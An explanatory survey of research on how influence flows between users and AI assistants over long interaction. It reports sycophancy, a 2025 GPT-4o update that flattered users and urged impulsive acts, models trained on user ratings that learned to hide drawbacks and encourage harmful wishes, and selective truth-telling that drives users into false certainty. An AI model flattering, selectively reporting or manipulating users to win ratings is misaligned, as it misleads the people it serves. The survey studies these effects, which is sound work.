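# Measuring which way influence flows in long human-AI interaction

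## What it means to steer or be steered in a long exchange

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large collections of text to continue the text they receive. Many people return to the same assistant for weeks or months with questions about work, health, politics or their private lives. Over that time, the assistant's answers usually become better suited to the user, and the user's opinions and habits may shift toward the answers. Researchers who study the direction of influence try to determine how much of this growing agreement came from each side.

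According to *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of opinion change in conversations between people and models, research on human-computer interaction has largely treated influence as "a one-way street". Studies of influence in only one direction could not show whether an assistant that adapts to its user becomes better at changing the user's mind, easier for the user to influence, or both.

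### How the loop works

The model produces each answer from the user's latest message, the earlier messages in the conversation, and any instructions the company has placed before them. The user reads the answer, perhaps acts on it, and writes again. By the twentieth message, the model is working from a text that contains a lot of the user's framing, along with the model's earlier answers.

Memory, meaning information about a user that a system carries from one session to the next, extends the loop across conversations. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, kept a list of notes, which it mostly wrote when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the assistant has also drawn on past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces the 2026 version, describes a background process that compiles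 a picture of the user from many conversations without waiting for a request. In one example from the announcement, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a particular trigger. The question is identical, so the stored history accounts for the difference. The same mechanism can also carry over a user's politics or low opinion of a brother.

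Users and models also influence each other more slowly, through training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, may train new models on consumers' chats if they allow it, and on conversations they rate with a thumb up or down, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, added such ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including the ratings, so the ratings' own share is unknown. No single user caused the change, and for any one person it came from outside the conversation, partly through other users' ratings.

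A user who has talked to an assistant for months rates its responses according to tastes that the assistant may have helped to form. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in training generally, the relationship shapes both what the user wants and how the user judges whether the model has provided it.

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) use "entanglement" to mean that a person and an adaptive system influence each other over repeated sessions. They expect entanglement to produce drift, a gradual shift away from a baseline that the user often fails to notice. Because their paper is a framework and a research agenda, they conjecture about how common drift is but do not measure it.

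### Influence in each direction

User-to-model influence is the change in what a model says caused by a user's messages, stored history or feedback. Model-to-user influence is the change in a user's beliefs, preferences or actions caused by the model's words. Influence in either direction can be unintended, and so can persuasion, which here means changing a person's belief or choice through words.

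Influence can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, compared the writing style of users and models in real ChatGPT transcripts in eight languages. The models moved toward their users' style far more than people do with each other, while the users adapted to the model about as much as they would to another person. Adaptation in style doesn't show whether opinions moved, since a user could change sides on immigration without changing how they write.

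Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for identifying it. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or self-image, openly or by implication; the answer must shift toward it; and the shift must compromise accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, nor does agreeing with a user who is right. The last condition is hard to apply because it requires some idea of what the model would have answered without the user's influence. Sycophancy begins with the user influencing the model, but the model may then influence the user, who can grow more certain of a familiar view after hearing it from an apparently independent source, without having learned anything new.

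A preference shift is a change over time in what a person wants or chooses, whatever its cause. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that preferences change with age, hunger, scarcity and approaching deadlines. People also often value an option more after choosing it. Some of the change in any user over three months would therefore have happened without an assistant. This part is the natural preference shift, which formal models use as their baseline.

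Reversal of control is a lasting state in which the model shapes the user's goals and judgements more than the user shapes the model's conduct, without the user having knowingly chosen this. The definition excludes a single persuasive evening and a considered decision to follow the assistant's training plan. It also requires comparing influence on a person's goals with influence on a program's conduct, and the two have no common unit.

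### Who moved, and what moved them

Discussions of AI influence often conflate who changed, what caused the change, and whether the change was bad. An invented example shows how the first two questions differ.

A user and a model each rate a proposal to close a city centre to cars, from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). The user starts at 8 and the model at 2.

| Case | User: start, end | Model: start, end | Final gap | Where the user would have ended without the model |
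|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 2, 7 | 1 | not known |
| B | 8, 3 | 2, 2 | 1 | not known |
| C | 8, 3 | 2, 2 | 1 | 5 |

The gap shrank by five points in both cases, but only the model moved in case A and only the user moved in case B. A researcher who recorded only the gap could not tell the two cases apart. Recording both parties' positions at the start and the end is enough to show which party moved.

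The scores alone do not establish the cause, since they are identical throughout Cases B and C. In C, the user was already losing enthusiasm for the idea, perhaps after a local shop closed, and would have drifted to a score of 5 without using the assistant. The model therefore accounts for 2 of the 5 points of change.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the arithmetic, building on work by his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. Let *u* be the person, *t* the treatment (here, talking to the model) and *c* the comparison condition (not talking to it). Write *Y<sub>t</sub>(u)* for the person's score under the treatment and *Y<sub>c</sub>(u)* for the same person's score under the comparison. The causal effect is the difference:

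*Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)*

In case C, the model's effect is 3 − 5 = −2. The before-and-after change is 3 − 8 = −5, and the remaining −3 is natural preference shift. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some other cause, which matters here because "without the model" is vague. If the user had spent those evenings with a persuasive neighbour instead and ended at 4, the model's effect relative to the neighbour would be 3 − 4 = −1.

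The same subtraction can reveal influence even when the user's opinion doesn't appear to change. In case A, the user stays at 8. If that user would also have drifted to 5 alone, then the model, by coming to agree with the user, has kept the user's opinion three points higher than it would have been. A before-and-after measure would record zero influence. Sycophancy could easily work this way, by keeping people's opinions from changing.

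### Learning, delegation and loss of control

Nothing so far implies harm. The user in case B may have gone from 8 to 3 because the model corrected a mistaken belief about traffic, in which case the model strongly influenced the user by helping them learn.

Judging whether a change was bad requires a standard beyond the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation influences people toward some goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest argument and leaves them with beliefs they authentically endorse. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a similar view from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that hidden methods of changing preferences are wrong because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they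 want. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable by this standard. Kirk and colleagues also treat autonomy as central, but concede that it is hard to turn into a measure that separates legitimate preference change from undue influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates chat records for disempowerment potential, meaning the risk of distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions at odds with the user's values. Such ratings help assess harm but do not establish how far the model caused it.

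Delegation causes similar confusion, because someone who hands an assistant most of the work on a report may look dependent. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, separates who carries out a step from who governs the activity, meaning who sets the goal and the criteria, decides when to stop, and makes the final judgement. A person can keep all of that while the model searches, drafts and calculates, and someone who types every word may still have accepted the model's framing of the problem. Ru's scheme is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it implies that hours of use are a poor proxy for loss of control. After a bad error, for example, a user may consult the assistant as often as before but start checking its sources.

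*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, makes a related distinction between cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined subtask such as arithmetic, and what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's output as their own answer with hardly any scrutiny. Surrender on a homework problem is far from a reversal of control, which would require the surrender to last and to extend to the student's goals.

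### Obstacles that every method meets

During a study, users read the news, argue with friends, change jobs and fall ill, and any of these can change their opinions in the same week as a conversation with a model. If one of these events also prompted the conversation, the event's effect is even harder to separate from the conversation's.

The model may change as well. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a three-month study of ChatGPT in that period would very probably have included one. The company did not announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. A provider can also alter behaviour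 without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions or routing requests differently.

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 daily when its training data ended. It answered January 2026 on 23 days, the end of August on six, and both on one. On the August days, its comments were about 16% longer and its average score for proposed reforms was 3.41 rather than 3.67. The researchers infer that a different model or configuration was running under the same name, a change ordinary users could have noticed only by asking the same question. A model's report about itself is weak evidence, but here it changed along with the length of its comments and its scores.

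People choose when to use an assistant and when to give it up. As those who dislike its answers leave, the remaining users will appear to agree with it more and more, even if nobody has changed their mind. Heavy use can also result from a person's condition instead of causing it. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, so a finding that attached users are lonely would not show that the attachment made them lonely.

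Finally, a stated opinion may not match a belief. A user may say 3 to end an argument or to please a researcher. Asking for an opinion can also create one. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read the equivalent death rate, and they conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in it. The model's move from 2 to 7 in case A might not outlast the conversation. The definition of user-to-model influence therefore refers only to what the model says.

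### Rerunning the model but not the person

Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both *Y<sub>t</sub>(u)* and *Y<sub>c</sub>(u)* for the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. The problem hardly seems to arise with a light switch, because one can flick it on and off and compare. Holland attributes the difference to two assumptions: the result under the comparison condition does not depend on when the test takes place, and going through that condition first does not affect the later result under the treatment.

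A language model can come close to meeting both. Its parameters do not change during a conversation, and it carries information over from earlier conversations only through stored records, which a researcher can remove. The researcher can therefore replace the history with a different one, ask the same question and compare the answers, as OpenAI did with the underwater camera. Because answers vary by chance from run to run, the comparison needs to be repeated many times. Users can try a rough version with ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which leaves memory out.

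The comparison holds only while the model stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers can be sure of this only with open-weight models, whose parameters they can download and keep. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) shows the risk with a closed model. It reports that eight runs of one protocol on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 found strong coupling, a measure of influence between parts of the tested system. Eight repeat runs in June, under the same version name, all gave exactly zero. The paper considers an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, though a fault in the measuring software could also produce the zeros.

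People don't meet Holland's second condition, because anyone who repeats the experiment has already been changed by the first three months of conversation. Researchers therefore fall back on what Holland calls the statistical solution. They randomly assign some people to the model and others to a comparison condition, then subtract one group's average from the other's. This average can hide effects on individuals. If the model moves half its users up two points and the other half down two, the average effect is zero. The user in case C could take part in such a trial without learning that the model accounted for two of those five points.

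## Formal models of preference change and feedback

To measure how far a system changed someone's preferences, a researcher has to estimate what those preferences would have been without it, which nobody can observe. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next. Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to AI assistants.

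### Estimating where a user would have gone

The method first infers preferences from clicks. It represents a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u<sub>t</sub>*, and the item they pick as a list of the same length, *x<sub>t</sub>*. The item's value to that person is the dot product of the two lists, *x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub>*. Only the clicks are visible, so the researchers assume that the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to the person. They then train a neural network on records of what people saw and picked, to estimate each person's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the assumed rule, make the actual next click likely.

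The trained network can then predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. The new recommender supplies a list of items, the rule generates a simulated click, and the click is added to the person's history as if it had happened. Repeating these steps produces one path of preferences, and running the whole simulation many times shows how widely the paths vary.

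Finally, the method compares the predicted path with a baseline of "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust not to be a problem. For each item picked under the new recommender, it takes the item's value under the preferences that recommender has produced and subtracts its value under the baseline preferences. The total is the distance between the two paths:

*D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[ x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>new</sup> − x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> ]*

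*E* is the average over simulated paths. If a person clicks on a cycling video that they value at 8 but would have valued at 5 on the baseline path, that click adds 3. The formula counts a shift in preferences only if it changes the value of something the person picks. If someone loses their taste for poetry but the feed never contains a poem, the loss adds nothing to *D*.

To discourage such shifts, the researchers trained recommenders on a sum of three scores: the value of the recommended items under the person's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the baseline. A recommender can then do well only by offering things the person would have liked anyway. The test used simulated users because nobody can check estimates of real people's preferences against the truth. The table gives the scores of two recommenders trained to maximise their objective over a whole series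 of interactions.

| Preferences used to value the picked items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Baseline | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender drew users into a region of preferences where their clicks were more predictable. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them. The researchers had built that region into the simulation, so the result shows that the method can detect such a shift, but it is not evidence that real feeds cause one. The estimates were also least reliable in the case that mattered most, the engagement-only recommender. When the researchers trained and scored one with the learned model of users, its estimated total was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. The ranking of the recommenders was still correct despite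 this error.

### Who picks the baseline

The designer of the system picks the baseline. Carroll and colleagues considered using people's initial preferences, but then every change of mind would count as suspect. They preferred the natural preference shift, ideally the path a person's preferences would take if that person could see and digest all the available content. No such person exists to supply data, so they substituted the preference path of a user whose recommender picks items at random, reasoning that random choice at least removes the recommender's own agency.

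However, a random feed can still influence users. If nine in ten videos on a site are angry, random selection will produce a drift toward anger that gets counted as "natural". The substitute is even harder to apply to chat assistants, because having an assistant that answers at random is very different from having no assistant.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. They concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They also point out that judging a system against this baseline means giving up on helping people do better than they would have without the system, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

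The main example concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob wants never to see conspiracy content, and afterwards he always wants to see it. Both sets of preferences have equal standing in the mathematics. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but a different story attached to the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The choice of which preferences to use as the baseline therefore can't be derived from a formula. It requires a judgement about which changes are good for people, and at present the company that builds the system usually makes it.

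Bob's case also shows how a system rewarded by user feedback can gain by changing the user. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, because Bob still dislikes it. Each later piece scores +100. If training credits the system with Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third step. The paper compares eight training objectives and finds that each either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

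Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument by training a small language model on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage harmful wishes only in users who would reward it, even when those users were just 2% of the total. The researchers call the first set-up unrealistic. Their results show that training can produce such strategies, but don't measure how often commercial training does so.

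### How agreement can mislead a rational user

A bot can also influence its user without any incentive to do so. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a bot that gains nothing from what the user ends up believing and only validates what she has just said.

The user and the bot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (true in the model) or dangerous (false). In each round, the user voices one of the two views, with probability equal to her current belief in it. The bot draws two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user updates her belief. With probability *π*, the report is sycophantic, and the bot makes whichever claim would most strengthen the view she just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, the bot picks one of the two pieces at random and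 reports it truthfully.

The user updates her beliefs using Bayes' theorem. Her new belief in an answer is proportional to her old belief multiplied by the probability of getting the report she received if that answer were right. In the basic version, she is naive, meaning that she assumes the bot is impartial.

In the simulations, any one piece of evidence points to danger with probability 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe. Suppose the user starts at 50%, says she is worried about the flu shot, and hears something that points to danger. Her belief that vaccines are dangerous becomes

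*(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60*

A second such report raises it to 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. Each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so twelve more worrying reports than reassuring ones raise her belief from 50% to over 99%. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about where the evidence comes from. The process also reinforces itself, because a user who is 69% convinced of the danger will voice that view in 69% of rounds and so prompt more reports in its favour.

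Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who ever became 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial bot, hardly any did. The share was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. Fully sycophantic replies carry no information about vaccines, and users become certain of one side or the other depending on what they happened to say early on. The researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's view. It misled fewer users at every level, so false information alone does not explain the effect.

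To stop the bot from lying, the next version restricts it to true evidence, but the bot still chooses which of two pieces to mention. Since vaccines are safe in the model, each piece has a 0.4 chance of pointing to danger, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. An impartial bot would give a worried user a worrying fact in 40% of rounds, while a bot that always picks a worrying fact when it has one would do so in 64%. The naive user treats each fact as a random draw and gives it full weight.

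Selection also helps her whenever she voices the true view, because she then hears a reassuring fact in 84% of rounds instead of 60%. By the same arithmetic, the tipping point is about 71% belief in the false view. Above that level, the true facts she hears push her further from the truth on average. If she starts at 50%, hearing three more worrying reports than reassuring ones is enough to take her past it. In the simulations, truthful bots misled fewer naive users than lying bots did, but they still misled more of them as sycophancy increased.

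Warning users also helped. Users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much from its replies, went wrong far less often. With a bot that could lie, these informed users still went wrong more often than with an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate fell at higher levels because the flattery became easy to spot. A bot that only selected which truths to tell misled informed users more than one that could lie, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically. Some of the remaining increases were small, though even a small share of a billion users is a lot of people.

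The user in this model has no source of information besides the assistant. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence and find that it can free a trapped user if it is strong enough. They write the strength of the feedback loop as *a = a<sub>e</sub> × a<sub>f</sub>*, where *a<sub>e</sub>* is how strongly the assistant echoes the user and *a<sub>f</sub>* is how strongly the user responds to flattery. Below a critical value of *a*, a user with no prior leaning drifts back toward doubt. Above it, both extremes become stable, and a slight initial leaning determines which one the user reaches. These results come from equations that the researchers did not fit to data on people.

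### Sycophancy as biased sampling

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe sycophancy as a sampling problem. In their model, the user states a guess and the bot supplies the kind of evidence that would turn up if the guess were right. The user treats this evidence as if it came from the world.

They prove that this exchange leaves the average belief unchanged. The likelihoods from the vaccine example illustrate this. A user who gives answer A a probability of 0.6 guesses A 60% of the time. Evidence for A arrives with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and raises her belief in A to 0.36 / 0.52. Evidence for B arrives with probability 0.48 and lowers it to 0.24 / 0.48. Weighted by these probabilities, her average belief is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, the same as her starting belief.

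If 100 users start with a probability of 0.6 on A and continue long enough, about 60 will become almost certain of A and about 40 almost certain of B, whichever is true. The average stays near 0.6, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no influence, even though everyone had become nearly certain without learning anything.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

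| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The prompts for the first three groups called only for sequences that obeyed the true rule, so choosing which true examples to show was enough to raise or lower people's confidence. The effect on finding the rule is less certain, since the gap between people who saw sequences that fit their guesses and people who saw sequences that broke them (8.4% against 14.1%) could be chance. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave without giving a final rating, which may distort the large fall in confidence in that group. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the chatbot without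 instructions behaved like the one told to confirm guesses. However, their test for finding the rule counted any gap under about 12 percentage points as equivalent, a margin larger than either group's success rate.

Real assistants also supply information that the sampling model leaves out. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic and social choices. They found that chatting with a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together than having no chat did. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not reverse it.

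### When the model learns from the people it advises

The models so far concern one user and a bot whose rules stay fixed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a population whose beliefs feed back into the AI's training. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and so persistent that contrary evidence hardly affects it.

In their model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements of it and reports an overall belief to the AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. The people then update on the announcement as if it were independent evidence. But the announcement already includes their earlier beliefs, so they count those twice, and the AI absorbs the double-counted beliefs in the next round.

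The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Confidence that travels from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>, where *N* − 1 is the number of people. If this product is above 1, this returned confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate, and early errors become permanent. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to make early errors permanent. With a single user, either the user must trust the assistant's judgement more than their own, or the assistant must trust the user's more than its own.

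The theorem shows that, above the threshold, the final estimate will almost surely differ from the truth, but not by how much, so the result is weaker than the phrase "false belief" suggests. Two later models also have thresholds. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026), errors die out only if a single factor, which combines the spread of mistakes between people with the AI's retraining on those mistakes, stays below 1. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), if the AI updates too quickly on beliefs it has helped to shape, practically no way of weighting different people's beliefs will reliably improve what the population learns.

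Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had been given all their opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. The result is hard to extend to people because the researchers told the copies to consult the authority and set how much they trusted it.

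The WildChat test used 837,989 real conversations, held over about a year by 167,062 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If people's ideas were narrowing, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time. If retraining on human data was contributing, the trend should also turn downward when the site switched to a new version of a model.

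The first prediction had mixed results. On the main measure, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The second prediction had stronger support. Diversity took a significant downward turn at all three version changes with available data, although other measures of diversity gave weaker or conflicting results for one of the three. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed downward, but only two significantly.

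The hypothesis therefore has only partial support, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the drops occurred. Besides being trained on recent human data, a new version may, among other differences, write differently or suit different tasks, and either could change what people type. People's messages could also become narrower without their beliefs narrowing. The test might detect an effect of the model on its users, but it assumes the other half of the loop, in which users' beliefs shape the next version.

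### Steering by mirroring

The fully sycophantic bot in the vaccine model takes its position entirely from the user, so user-to-model influence is as strong as it can be. Model-to-user influence is also strong, because half of the bot's users end up certain of something false, which would almost never have happened with an impartial bot. Evidence that a user influences a model is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't influence the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports two-way amplification of this kind in simulated conversations, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) in the chat logs of people with delusions.

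Asking what share of the change each side caused may also make no sense. In the equations of Ghosh and colleagues, the strength of the loop is the assistant's echoing multiplied by the user's response to flattery. If either is zero the loop disappears, so neither has a share of its own. A researcher can still study the effect of changing one factor while holding the other fixed. For example, one could isolate the effect of mirroring by giving users with the same initial views either a mirroring bot or an impartial one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a simpler check on the bot alone, in which a nearly undecided user opens several separate conversations and leans a slightly different way in each. A bot that supports conflicting conclusions may be sycophantic.

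Users' behavior alone may not show what produced it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results at a fixed rate. They prove that an unbiased person in a world with different payoffs would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. The 2022 method for recommenders avoids this difficulty only by assuming how preferences produce clicks.

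Confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe, is different because an observer can expose it by intervening. If the observer makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. Whether passive observation could also detect this bias is still an open question. Chat logs contain words as well as choices, so the proof does not apply to them directly. But the same reasoning suggests that having the assistant disagree for a while, and seeing whether the user changes course, could show whether the user's confidence rests on evidence or on the assistant's agreement.

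## Tests of how far a user's history changes the model

Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without a user's history shows how far that history changes the model. In the example of the car-free city centre, this comparison could detect the model's move in case A but not the user's move in case B.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran the comparison with histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, which ran OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's exchanges in one continuous conversation. On average, students sent 90 messages each, and their conversations reached about 34,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

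The researchers then gave these histories to several models and looked for two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, a model might explain a tax policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would, without telling them they are right.

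To test for agreement, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts as dilemmas that any student might face, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human raters about 81% of the time.

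The models answered with no history, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile, which was a model's summary of the student based on those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
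| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in under a third of its replies without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They did not test the same instruction with a stranger's profile, which would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the information.

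A fourth condition used a synthetic history of unrelated factual and writing chats, matched in length to the student's own. It contained nothing about the user, yet it raised agreement by 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama. This makes it a better baseline than an empty conversation for measuring the user's influence. The real conversations added only 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Llama over this baseline, and nothing for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's figure is not very reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers had to exclude those.

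### Mirroring a view requires knowing it

For the political test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible US government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes. Students saw one answer written with their history and one written without it, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their views. On average, the history did not significantly change the ratings (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini).

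The models' answers matched a student's views more closely when the model had guessed that student's politics more accurately from the history. The researchers had asked the models for these guesses, and the students scored them from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with a match that was closer by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Claude, that amounts to a difference of 0.4 on the four-point scale between a student whose politics it guessed very accurately and one whose politics it declined to guess.

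A model can flatter without any information about the user, since most people who ask "Was I wrong?" would like to hear "no". But to slant an account of immigration policy toward a user, it needs information about which way the user leans, and two weeks of questions about coursework, recipes and statistics software may not provide that. The models declined to guess students' politics far more often than their personalities. Jain and colleagues expect stronger mirroring over longer periods but did not test this. Part of the link may also come from the raters, because the same students scored both the guesses and the answers, and a generous student would score both high.

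The study did not measure whether the students themselves changed during the two weeks, for example in their political opinions.

### The same comparison on newer models

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) included a stranger's profile, which earlier tests lacked. The researchers, mostly at Meta, tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to draw agreement from the model. Each message came from an invented person with a known background. The researchers counted agreement as a fault only when the person's claim called for correction or qualification.

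A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the user's message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on what the profile said about the user. Agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect fell by almost half when 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message.

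That unrelated conversation, a long series of maths, science and coding questions, slightly lowered inappropriate agreement when it appeared alone, by 1.45 points. Jain and colleagues had found the opposite with their synthetic histories. The two studies used different models and different filler, and the difference in filler may explain the conflicting results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Prasad with 80,433 trials on six models. Whether the earlier messages leaned toward agreement or correction mattered much more than their length. In the Meta study, chatty personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about two points even when they belonged to a different invented person. Some of what looks like a model adapting to its user may therefore be a response to personal conversation in general.

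### What a memory system keeps

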